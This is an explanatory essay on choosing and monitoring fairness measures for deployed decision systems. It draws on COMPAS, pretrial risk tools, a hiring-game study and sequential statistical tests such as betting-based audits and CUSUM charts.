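Anyone who monitors a decision system has to choose which figures to track, and figures from the same records can point in opposite directions. For example, ProPublica's counts of wrong COMPAS flags look different depending on what we divide them by:

| Wrong flags as a share of | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
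| People flagged | 37% | 41% |
| Everyone scored | 22% | 14% |

Black defendants fared worse on the first and third measures, and white defendants on the second. No imperfect score can equalise every measure when base rates differ, so someone has to decide which matter most for a particular decision. A good way to start is to ask what a mistake does and who suffers from it.

### Matching the measure to the harm

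*Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes punitive decisions from assistive ones. Detention hurts the people detained, so those wronged are the people a court detains by mistake, and the monitor should compare false positives across groups. Extra care helps the patients who get it, so the monitor should compare how often the hospital misses people in need from each group. Hiring also helps the people selected, but employers seldom learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so they usually compare selection rates.

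| Decision | Mistake that wrongs the person | What to compare | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention before trial | Detaining someone who would not have reoffended | False positive rate | It depends partly on base rates, and nobody sees what detained people would have done |
| Extra care | Leaving out someone who needs it | Share of people in need who get a place | It requires a sound measure of need |
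| Hiring | Rejecting someone who would do the job well | Selection rate for each job | It ignores qualifications |

A court must also count the people it releases who go on to reoffend, because their victims suffer from that mistake.

A court cannot directly calculate its false positive rate because it cannot observe whether the defendants it detained would have committed misconduct if released. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* addresses this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges in New York City, where cases are assigned to judges almost randomly. A machine-learning algorithm recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, although its training data did not include race. This disparity accounted for 77% of the total racial gap in its recommendations.

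Rodolfa and colleagues worked on an assistive decision in Los Angeles. The City Attorney's Office wanted to prepare social service plans for people likely to return on minor charges, so that it could offer them help instead of ordinary sentencing. It had the staff to prepare about 150 plans, so the team built a model to choose 150 people from 415,614 with more than one previous case or jail booking. In the first half of 2017, 109 of those 150 (73%) had a new case or booking, compared with 4.4% of the whole pool.

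A new case is a poor measure of crime, but it was the event the office needed to predict, because the office would use a plan only if the person came back.

With 150 places for the 18,374 people who came back, any model would have missed more than 99% of them. False negative rates were therefore close to 100% in every group and revealed little. The team compared recall instead, which is the share of returning people who got a place. Recall was 0.66% for white people and no higher than 0.81% for any group, but it was considerably lower for Hispanic people. The team offered the office several ways to respond:

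- It could expand the programme to 218 people, which would bring every group close to the highest recall.
- It could expand to 228 people and give higher recall to groups whose members returned more often, which might narrow the gap in return rates over time.
- It could keep 150 places and balance recall in either of these ways. The share of correct picks would fall from 72.7% to 70.7%, or three people.

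All these options assume that the plans help, and Rodolfa and colleagues say the office should test that assumption regularly. The measure of need matters just as much. A hospital that compared recall among the patients with the highest costs would have missed the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found, because cost understated how ill Black patients were.

### The case for a single cut-off

Balancing recall in Los Angeles meant setting a different cut-off for each group. Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues object to this kind of adjustment. They consider calibrated scores with one cut-off for everyone fair, because people with the same risk get the same treatment. They also warn that forcing parity between groups can harm the groups it is meant to help.

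In a hypothetical example, a court scores two groups of 100 people for risk and detains anyone who scores above 50%.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk | 50 | 25 |
| People with a 20% risk | 50 | 75 |
| Detained who would not have reoffended | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

The court could lower the first group's false positive rate to 14% by releasing about 29 of its higher-risk members. About 17 of them would reoffend, and many of their victims might belong to the same group. Or it could raise the second group's rate to 33% by detaining about 17 people with a 20% risk. That would jail 13 more people who would not have reoffended, without helping anyone in the first group.

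The example is a strong argument against equalising rates mechanically, but it assumes that the scores measure risk correctly. If heavier policing has inflated the first group's scores, its members are less likely to reoffend than members of the second group with the same score, so a single cut-off treats them more harshly than equally risky members of the second group.

A calibrated score with a single cut-off can be unfair even when the records are accurate. In the earlier bank example, half of each group had a 96% chance of repaying a loan and half had an 80% chance. Suppose the bank ignores the finances of everyone in group B and gives them all the group's average, 88%. The score is calibrated, because 88% of them would repay. But with a cut-off of 90%, the bank would reject all of group B, including 50 people who are as likely to repay as those it accepts from group A.

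Rodolfa and colleagues also defend separate cut-offs because they make a trade-off explicit. An organisation that chooses a fairer but less accurate model makes the same trade-off, since it turns away someone who would have qualified under the other model. Separate cut-offs did little harm in Los Angeles, where they affected three people in 150, but they could do far more in decisions about detention.

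A gap in error rates is better used as a warning than as a target. Narayanan (2025) recalls in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that he and his co-authors took this view in *Fairness and Machine Learning*. They thought that unequal error rates were worth measuring but that fairness measures should never become constraints on a system.

### The four-fifths benchmark

US regulators have a benchmark for selection rates, commonly known as the four-fifths rule. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, describe its two parts. First, the selection-rate ratio must be below 0.8. Second, the difference must be too large to put down to chance, which they test with

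*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. A *z* of at least 1.96 in either direction counts as statistically significant.

Suppose an employer accepts 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. With 200 applicants in each group, *z* is 3.0, and the result deserves investigation. With 20 in each group, *z* is only 0.95. A small employer's ratio could therefore stay below 0.8 for years without enough evidence to distinguish it from chance.

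The ratio also depends on which outcome the employer counts. If a first screening accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.92, which looks like a small gap, but the second group's rejection rate is five times the first's. Small gaps can also compound. Three rounds of selection with a ratio of 0.9 each produce an overall ratio of 0.73, so an employer should check the whole process as well as each stage.

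An employer with a low ratio hasn't necessarily broken the law, because there may be a legitimate reason for the difference. The process can also be unfair when the ratio is high, since an employer can select the same share of each group while turning away better-qualified applicants from one of them.

### How totals hid gaps in a hiring tool

Bommasani and colleagues studied a hiring tool made by pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The tool recommends applicants who score above 0.5, and a person is unlikely to consider applications from those who score lower.

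The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all positions combined, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate was 90% of the highest, so the tool passed the four-fifths test.

They then tested each position separately, leaving out positions where too few applicants had reported their race:

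| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions that failed | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most favoured group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Among hundreds of tests, some will fail by chance, so the percentages in the table include a correction. Without it, 17.6% of positions failed for Black applicants and 8.5% for Asian applicants.

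Totals across jobs can hide gaps that run in opposite directions, because the gaps cancel out. Sarah Bana, one of the study's lead authors, gave the example of a model that picks too many members of one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for each type of job. The warehouse accepts 80 Black and 60 white applicants, and the finance firm accepts 30 Black and 50 white applicants. Each group has 110 acceptances from 200 applications, so the ratio of Black to white acceptance rates is 1.0 overall, but it is 0.6 for finance jobs.

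Overall acceptance rates can also differ between groups when the rates for each job do not. Suppose the warehouse accepts 80% of applicants from every group and the finance firm accepts 20%. If three-quarters of one group apply to the finance firm and the rest to the warehouse, while the other group does the reverse, their overall acceptance rates are 35% and 65%. The difference comes entirely from where people applied. It may still deserve attention, but changing the selection model would not fix it.

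Only about 40% of applicants in the Stanford study reported their race, so the figures probably miss some racial gaps. Bommasani and colleagues could not judge whether the applicants were suited to the jobs or see whom the employers hired. Their results also come from one company's games and may not apply to software that reads résumés.

Even so, the study gives a good reason to measure systems in use. The company aims to remove bias from every model before release, and outside researchers found that the seven models they inspected had been constrained in training to avoid such disparities. But applicants to a particular job may differ from the people on whom a company tests its model.

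The study also measured how many applicants got no recommendation for any position they applied to, which no single employer can see. Among people who applied to ten positions, the figure was 4%, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Some positions at different companies shared the same model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm makes total exclusion more likely. If 90 firms use the same ranking to hire one person each from 100 candidates, each firm takes the best candidate still available, and ten people are left without a job. Ten would also be left if each firm had its own ranking. The argument is weaker for a tool with a pass mark, because a rejected applicant's score does not rise when other people find jobs.

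### From the score to the decision

A recommendation affects people only through what someone does with it. Several studies of American courts show how far the two can diverge.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment uses age and criminal history to score a person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime. Court staff gave the judge the scores and a recommendation only when the case number was even. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge released 74.4% of people without requiring payment when given the scores and 74.8% when not. There was some evidence that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. The effect on racial gaps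 was small.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed the same trial and found no significant improvement in the accuracy of the judge's decisions when the judge saw the tool's recommendation. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases without seeing it and in 24.5% after seeing it. Following the tool every time would have led to worse decisions, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would not have committed a crime if released without bail.

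The scores had more influence in Utah, where judges set bail from written files without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from a similar trial there. Judges released 23.6% of people without cash bail when they saw the PSA, compared with 18.3% when they did not. The Utah judges were generally harsher than the tool's recommendations, while the Dane County judge was more lenient. This contrast may come from local rules as well as from the judges, because the scores work the same way everywhere but each area has its own rules for turning them into recommendations.

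Before June 2011, Kentucky judges could see defendants' risk levels but received no advice on how to use them. A new policy then recommended against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared changes in these cases with changes in high-risk cases, and also compared defendants just above and below the cutoff between moderate and high risk. The recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cutoff. Albright suggests that judges who follow official advice expect less blame if the defendant reoffends.

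The racial effects in Kentucky also depended on the judges. In slides on the same research, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same predicted risk. Another study, which Narayanan quotes, found that judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within the same county, release increased by similar amounts for Black and white defendants. A statewide figure would not show whether the problem was how judges treated individuals or which courts followed the tool.

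Virginia introduced risk scores into sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent crimes out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just either side of the cut-off. Those who narrowly qualified for an alternative to prison were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one. Overall, after the policy began, the people it covered were no more or less likely to be locked up than those it did not cover, and there was no robust evidence that they reoffended less.

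Age explains part of this result. Young people had high scores, but judges were often lenient with them because they saw young people as less to blame. Under the new system, young people's chance of going to prison or jail rose by 4 percentage points relative to older people. In a simulation in which judges always followed the recommendations, it rose by 15 points. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the racial gap widened across the state as a whole. In the courts that relied most on the scores, however, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for other defendants, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. In the published 2024 version, they concluded that always following the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened sentences for young people.

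Monitoring only the PSA's error rates would have missed most of this. For each case, a court needs to record the score, the recommendation, the judge's decision and whether the person was released, since some people cannot pay even a small bail. It can then compare how often judges override the tool, whether to be harsher or more lenient, for people of different groups with the same score in the same court.

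It also matters whether the decision does any good, because a flag can be correct without justifying the decision that follows. Imai and colleagues point out in the Utah study that a risk score predicts what will happen if a judge releases someone, but not whether bail would change that outcome. Some people would be rearrested either way, and bail may make rearrest more likely for others.

### What equal statistics leave out

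Narayanan thinks fairness is a property of the whole process that decides about people, including the officials, the rules and the opportunities to appeal, so asking whether the algorithm alone is fair is "effectively a category error". He argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, readers could still object to jailing people for crimes they have not committed, or to a secret score that defendants cannot challenge.

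Narayanan's best example is hiring software that may not work. Journalists tested Retorio, a tool that assesses applicants on video, and found that digitally adding a bookshelf behind an applicant produced a much higher score. Narayanan knows of no vendor of such tools that has allowed an independent audit of whether they predict job performance, although many advertise that they have passed bias audits. Choosing applicants by coin toss would also pass a bias audit, because on average it selects the same share of every group. Applicants would still have to perform for a machine and be accepted or rejected for no good reason.

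The court studies support Narayanan's claim that a score's statistics are a poor guide to what happens to people. But the hospital case suggests that he goes too far when he says these statistics have "at best a nebulous relationship" with outcomes. In that case, a statistical comparison of Black and white patients showed that the software was predicting the wrong thing, and this led to a less biased label. Narayanan himself credits campaigners for algorithmic fairness with several corrections of this kind.

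Ben Green, another critic of purely statistical fairness, argues for a substantive approach, which considers the social inequalities around a decision as well as the decision itself. In the hospital, that would mean asking why Black patients received less care for the same illnesses and whether places in the programme needed to be so scarce. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) analysed 526 papers from the field's two leading conferences and concluded that most had commendable goals but dealt only superficially with harm to marginalised groups.

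Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want every important audit to answer four questions:

1. Who defined the problem?
2. Who controls the system?
3. Who receives the benefits and bears the errors?
4. Who can contest the decision?

The first matters because an audit that begins after an organisation has set the goal may only confirm that the system pursues it consistently. In the hospital, someone had to decide to use next year's costs as a measure of medical need. Ragnedda and Ruiu overstate what a better label could achieve, because they quote the result of the hospital simulation instead of the result from the model trained to predict illness. But even that model nearly doubled the share of Black patients among the patients it ranked highest.

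### Measuring harm and redress

A monitor can turn many of these concerns into figures. Appeals are an obvious place to start, but the share that succeed is misleading on its own. Suppose a welfare office wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals lodged | 60 | 10 |
| Appeals upheld | 40 | 8 |
| Share of appeals upheld | 67% | 80% |
| Share of wrong refusals corrected | 40% | 8% |

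Group B wins a larger share of its appeals, but the office leaves 92 wrong refusals in that group uncorrected. A low number of appeals can mean that the office makes few mistakes or that people do not know how to appeal. To tell the difference, the office has to recheck a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

When the office measures how long it takes to correct an error, it should count from the date of the original decision, because people may need months to find help and lodge an appeal. It also has to include unresolved cases. If it settles 80 appeals in 30 days each and leaves 20 open for a year, the average for settled cases is still 30 days.

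Harm per wrong decision matters because equal error rates can hide unequal losses. Suppose a court wrongly flags 20% of the people in each of two groups who would not have reoffended. In one group, a wrong flag leads to an average of ten extra days in jail, because few people can afford bail. In the other, it leads to three. Averaged over everyone who would not have reoffended, that is two extra days per person in the first group and 0.6 in the second. Ragnedda and Ruiu would also count the delay, paperwork and cost of appealing that an automated system passes on to the people it assesses.

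Some harms are hard to compare. Narayanan describes a survey by Stevenson and Mayson that asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail does grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify jailing them. Other survey questions might give different results, but a court that sets a risk cut-off for jailing people has already weighed the harm of jail against the harm of crime, even if only implicitly.

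An organisation also needs to compare these figures with those for the process the system replaced. The system may treat people better or worse than the officials who decided before it, whether or not its error rates are equal. The cleanest method is to keep deciding a random share of cases the old way, as Dane County and Utah did. Where that is impossible, an organisation can compare changes among people the system covers with changes among similar people it does not cover, as Stevenson and Doleac did. Either way, it has to save the records of earlier decisions before it switches over.

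### Who should choose

Engineers can calculate the harm each option would cause, but they have no special authority to decide how many needless days in jail are justified to prevent one crime. In Los Angeles, the data scientists discussed the options in detail with policymakers at the City Attorney's Office. That kept the decision with public officials, though people who had been through the courts might have known more about whether the plans would help them. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that affected communities should have a say in a system's goals before launch, instead of only reporting harm afterwards.

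People who have faced automated decisions can identify harms that official records leave out. A welfare agency may record a two-week delay as a minor inconvenience, while the applicant knows it meant missing the rent. Applicants may also know why so few people appeal, or which question on a form people often misunderstand.

Asking people to rank definitions of fairness in the abstract is unlikely to work. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that people discover what they value mostly by choosing between particular policies. People can more easily say whether a programme should serve 150 people or 228, and who would gain a place, than whether fairness requires equal recall or recall in proportion to need.

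Affected people will not always agree. Defendants and victims of crime often belong to the same communities and may want different cut-offs, so an official who answers to the public still has to make the final choice and explain it. That official should publish the chosen measures before seeing results. Otherwise the supplier of a score like COMPAS can report how reliable the score's flags are and leave out its false positive rates.

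## Gathering the records and testing them

Once an organisation has chosen its measures, someone has to keep the records needed to calculate them. Barcelona's job agency had five years of entries, but nobody could tell from them whether the platform or the analysts had caused the gaps in shortlisting. Even with good records, an organisation that tests a fair system every month will sooner or later see a gap that arose by chance, so it needs a test designed for repeated use.

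### What to log

For each case, the log should contain:

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Score, and the cut-off in force that day | To calculate error rates and notice a change of cut-off |
| Model version, and the inputs it used | To tell the effect of an update from a change in the people scored |
| Final decision, and any override with its reason | To separate the software's errors from the staff's |
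| Outcome, and the date when follow-up ends | To avoid counting cases too early |
| Group membership, and how the organisation learned it | To compare groups and allow for mistakes in the grouping |
| Whether chance played a part in the decision | To estimate outcomes for people the system would refuse |

Staff or software should save these facts at the time of the decision. If a database later overwrites an old address or charge with a new one, nobody can reconstruct what the model used.

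Model versions are easy to overlook. Suppose one group's false positive rate rises in June, the month the supplier installed an update. If both model versions and the inputs are on file, engineers can run the two versions on the same people and see whether the update caused the rise. Ceross and Zhu (2026) add in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* that only the model records can prove that two versions are identical. Two models may agree on every case in a sample and still treat other people differently.

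### When group membership is missing

Asking people is usually the best way to learn their group, but many do not answer, as with most of the applicants in the pymetrics data. People who expect discrimination may be the least willing to reply, so the gaps measured among those who do reply could be smaller than the real ones. An organisation can ask after the decision, on a separate form, and keep the answers away from the staff who decide. It should also track people who gave no answer as a separate group. If the system makes far more mistakes about them, the figures for everyone else are an unreliable guide to how it treats people overall.

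Some organisations estimate race from surnames and addresses instead. Suppose that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the estimates are right for 80% of those labelled Black and 80% of those labelled white. With the COMPAS false positive rates of 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, the measured rates would be 40.6% and 27.8%, so the gap would appear to be 12.8 percentage points rather than 21.4.

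Estimating race from addresses can also exaggerate a gap in error rates. For example, two districts of equal size might have opposite racial mixes, with Riverside 75% Black and 25% white, and Hillside 25% Black and 75% white. The system wrongly flags 40% of non-reoffenders in Riverside and 20% in Hillside, whatever their race. The true rates are then 35% for Black people and 25% for white people. An analyst who assumes that everyone in Riverside is Black and everyone in Hillside is white will get 40% and 20%, which doubles the gap. This happens because a person's address affects both the flag and the guess about race. To correct for such errors, the organisation can ask a random sample of people for their race and check the estimates' accuracy separately for people it flagged and people it did not.

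The law may restrict both methods. The European Union treats data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories, which organisations may use only under narrow exceptions. Sex and age are not special categories, so an employer there can compare men with women far more easily than it can compare ethnic groups.

In July 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act widened one of these exceptions by adding Article 4a, which allows the use of special-category data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the provider of a high-risk system may use such data only as far as strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not achieve the aim. The EU's data protection authorities supported the goal in an opinion on the draft but warned against lowering the protection of personal data, according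 to a summary on Mondaq. The same amendment postponed the Act's main duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), so organisations may use the data before many of the duties that might require it take effect.

The condition about other data should be easier to meet for monitoring than for a test before launch. Testers can use invented applicants to see how a model responds to a change of name, but not to find out which real applicants a bank turned down by mistake.

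### When outcomes arrive late or never

A court that defines reoffending as rearrest within two years has to wait two years before counting each person's result, even if the person is rearrested in the first week. Otherwise it will repeat the follow-up error in ProPublica's data.

Meanwhile the court can track an earlier outcome, such as rearrest within three months. This is useful only if the gap between groups at three months resembles the gap at two years, which the court can check in its old files. Some people who count as wrongly flagged at three months will have reoffended by the end of the second year, and their share may differ between groups.

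Outcomes that never arrive, the problem of selective labels, are harder to handle. If a bank lends to a random tenth of those it would normally refuse, each of these loans can stand for ten rejected applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved by the system | 600 | 400 |
| Approved borrowers who repaid | 570 (95%) | 380 (95%) |
| Rejected by the system | 400 | 600 |
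| Rejected applicants who got a loan at random | 40 | 60 |
| Of these, repaid | 20 | 48 |
| Rejected applicants who would have repaid (estimate) | 200 | 480 |
| Good borrowers whom the system rejected (estimate) | 26% | 56% |

Among approved borrowers, the groups look identical, and only the random loans show that the system turns away more than half of the good borrowers in group B.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, build this kind of weighting into a test for deployed systems. The sampling rules can change over time and differ between groups, as long as the auditor knows how likely each kind of person was to enter the data. If the auditor has only a rough estimate of the population's make-up, the test still works provided there are known limits on the estimate's error. In an experiment with health insurance data, uneven sampling by region slowed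 the test but did not push the rate of false alarms above the chosen limit.

Weighting cannot help with people who had no chance of entering the data. If the bank refuses everyone below a certain score, there is nobody below that score to give extra weight to. Courts cannot release people at random to see what happens, so they must use less direct methods, such as comparing lenient and strict judges.

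### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Suppose the court tests the gap in false positive rates every month, using only that month's new outcomes. It raises an alarm if a gap at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time in a fair system. If the system is fair, each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of no false alarms in 24 tests over two years is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%, so the court has about a 71% chance of at least one.

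Rerunning the test each month on all the cases so far is somewhat better, because the results overlap. With equal numbers of cases each month, the chance of a false alarm over 24 checks is about 26%. That chance keeps rising with further checks, and a false alarm is eventually certain if the court never stops testing.

The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among the checks. With 24 checks, each gets about 0.2%, so a gap has to be about 3.1 standard errors wide to count, instead of 1.96. This works when the number of checks is known in advance. For monitoring with no end date, Chugg and colleagues tried halving the allowance at each check, from 2.5% to 1.25% and so on. By the tenth check the allowance is 0.005%, and only a very large gap can trigger an alarm.

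They compared these approaches on credit, census and insurance data. Repeated testing without a correction was sometimes the quickest way to detect an unfair model, but in those cases it also raised false alarms about fair models more than half the time. The halving method was slow, and it exceeded the false-alarm limit in some runs where an unfair model replaced a fair one partway through, because its underlying test assumes that the order of the cases does not matter.

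Commercial monitoring can have the same problem. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify calculates bias measures for each scheduled batch of live data and sends an alert if the batch's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*. An organisation that uses these alerts should estimate how many a fair system would trigger in a year.

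### Testing by betting

Chugg and colleagues recommend a sequential test, which stays valid however often the auditor looks at the data. They describe it as a game played by a sceptic who thinks the system is unfair and bets on its next decisions. To apply it to COMPAS, take pairs of defendants who did not reoffend, one Black and one white, and proceed as follows:

1. The sceptic starts with wealth of 1.
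2. Before each pair, she chooses a stake, λ, between −1 and 1. A positive stake is a bet that the system flags Black defendants more often.
3. She looks at the two ratings. The difference is 1 if the system flagged only the Black defendant, −1 if it flagged only the white defendant, and 0 if it treated them alike.
4. She multiplies her wealth by the payoff, 1 + λ × difference.
5. If her wealth ever reaches 1/α, she raises the alarm. Here α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm, so a limit of 5% means an alarm at 20.

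With a stake of 0.45, the first few pairs might go like this:

| Pair | Black defendant | White defendant | Payoff | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not flagged | Not flagged | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Flagged | Not flagged | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 3 | Flagged | Flagged | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 4 | Not flagged | Flagged | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 5 | Flagged | Not flagged | 1.45 | 1.16 |
| 6 | Flagged | Not flagged | 1.45 | 1.68 |

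If the system flags both groups equally often, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average payoff is exactly 1 whatever the stake, and the sceptic's average wealth stays at 1. If 1,000 sceptics each bet on a fair system and stopped on reaching 20, on average no more than 50 could get there, because more than 50 would hold over 1,000 between them and push the average above 1. So on average no more than 5% can ever raise a false alarm. Ville's inequality (1939) makes this argument exact. It covers the whole history of the game, so the sceptic can check her wealth after every pair and stop whenever she likes.

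Most of these sceptics lose money, because a win followed by a loss multiplies wealth by 1.45 × 0.55, or about 0.80. If both groups had a false positive rate of 32%, a typical sceptic with this stake would lose about 5% per pair, while the gains of a few lucky ones would keep average wealth at 1.

With the real COMPAS rates, the system flags only the Black defendant in 0.449 × 0.765 = 34.3% of pairs and only the white defendant in 0.551 × 0.235 = 12.9%. The best fixed stake is the difference between these two figures divided by their sum, or about 0.45. Typical growth per pair is then

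1.45^0.343 × 0.55^0.129 ≈ 1.05

At 5% growth per pair, her wealth reaches 20 after about 60 pairs. With a stake of −0.45, she would be betting in the wrong direction and would typically lose about 15% per pair.

A real auditor does not know the best stake in advance. The sceptic could divide her starting money equally among ten different stakes, one of which is 0.45. Even if the other nine earn nothing, her total reaches 20 once the money on 0.45 has grown 200-fold, which takes about 105 pairs. Chugg and colleagues use a faster-adapting rule that starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after each pair based on the results so far, keeping it between −½ and ½. They proved that the test will eventually detect any constant gap, but their upper limit on the average wait is very loose. For the COMPAS gap, it is nearly 20,000 pairs, far more than Broward County could have supplied in two years.

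Results from the two groups rarely arrive in pairs. When several Black defendants' results come in before the next white defendant's, the auditor waits and then uses the average for the Black defendants. If time or money runs out before an alarm, the auditor may, under the published test, draw a random number between 0 and 1 and raise the alarm if wealth is at least that number divided by α. An auditor who stopped with a wealth of 10 would have a 50% chance of raising the alarm. This step is mathematically valid, but a public body would have trouble explaining to a supplier or defendant that a random draw settled the question.

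The same procedure works for a system that starts fair and becomes unfair later, provided the gap lasts. It may miss a gap that opens and then closes. The CUSUM chart, which adds up small excesses over time, is an alternative for catching recent changes. The version in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* counts only the part of the gap above 11 percentage points and triggers an alert when the running total passes 10. A steady monthly gap of 13 points adds two points a month, so it triggers an alert in the sixth month.

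*KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM to gaps between patient groups in clinical models and reports the average time between false alarms and the delay before it detects a real change. A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm about almost any fair system with noisy data, so its user has to decide how often is acceptable. It suits routine warnings that somebody can check easily. The betting test is better for a formal finding of unfairness, because the 5% limit applies to the entire period of monitoring.

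An organisation may want an estimate of the gap as well as an alarm. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors that update the estimate after each event. Some give a margin of error that holds for all the estimates at once, while others give one that holds only for each estimate taken separately. Anyone who may act on the estimate at any time needs the first kind.

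### Tolerance limits and small groups

The basic betting test checks for any gap, so with enough cases it will detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. That makes it a poor alarm for a court, because unequal rearrest rates produce some gap in false positives even with an ordinary, well-calibrated score.

To set a tolerance, the sceptic subtracts it from the difference before each bet, so the payoff becomes 1 + λ × (difference − tolerance). She divides her money between two games, one for each direction, and raises the alarm if the money in either game reaches 40 times its starting amount. With a tolerance of 10 points, the best stake in the COMPAS test would fall to about 0.25, her money would grow by only 1.5% per pair, and the alarm would take about 250 pairs instead of 60. The test takes longer when the true gap is closer to the tolerance.

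With more than two groups, Chugg and colleagues line the groups up and compare each with the next, so four groups need three games, each with an alarm at 60. For a gap as large as that in COMPAS, this raises the wait only from 60 pairs to about 82. But the wait can be much longer if the groups are ordered so that neighbours have similar rates. If the false positive rates are 20%, 27%, 34% and 41%, in that order, neighbours differ by only seven points while the extremes differ by 21. Because the wait grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, detecting a seven-point difference takes about nine times as long as detecting a 21-point one. Comparing all six pairs of groups would test the extremes directly, which is well worth raising each alarm to 120.

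No choice of stake can make up for too few cases. If a county has only 20 non-reoffenders from a small group and the false positive rate is about 30%, even an ordinary test run once cannot reliably distinguish a gap of less than about 20 percentage points from chance.

Ferrara uses different methods for large and small groups and calculates the smallest gap that can be detected in a group of each size. He calls the range below that a "no-power zone", where there are too few data to reject the assumption of fairness. A monitoring report should list groups in this zone as untested rather than as having no gap. The county could then combine several years' data, pool its records with those of other counties that use the same system, or have someone read the individual files.

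### Watching COMPAS as it happened

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, replayed ProPublica's data in date order to see how soon a monitor would have detected the gap. Their program opens a record when the county scores a defendant and logs any new offence in it. After 730 days, it adds the result to the group's total and closes the record. Reoffenders' records also stay open for the full 730 days, which avoids the mistake in ProPublica's file.

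In the first weeks, a handful of results could produce a large gap by chance. The researchers therefore started each group with 100 imaginary people, half of them flagged, whose influence faded as real results arrived. The program was set to raise an alarm when the gap between groups passed 10 percentage points. It raised one less than a month after the first two-year outcomes, and the gap in false positive rates stayed well above that limit.

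They counted scores above 6 as high risk and attributed that cut-off to ProPublica, which had used 5 and above. The speed is plausible at either cut-off. With ProPublica's rates, the gap would pass 10 points after about 88 non-reoffenders from each group, and the county scored about 100 white defendants a month who did not reoffend. Based on the figures of 60 and 105 pairs, the betting test would need two to five weeks.

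The imaginary people reduce early false alarms but, unlike the betting test, do not limit them to a known rate. They can even cause false alarms when one group is much smaller than the other. Suppose the true false positive rate is 20% in both groups. After 1,000 non-reoffenders in the large group, its estimated rate is (200 + 50)/1,100, or 23%. After 50 in the small group, its estimated rate is (10 + 50)/150, or 40%. The monitor would report a gap of 17 points where none exists. The method allows the imaginary people's flag rate to be set close to the overall rate, which would largely avoid this problem.

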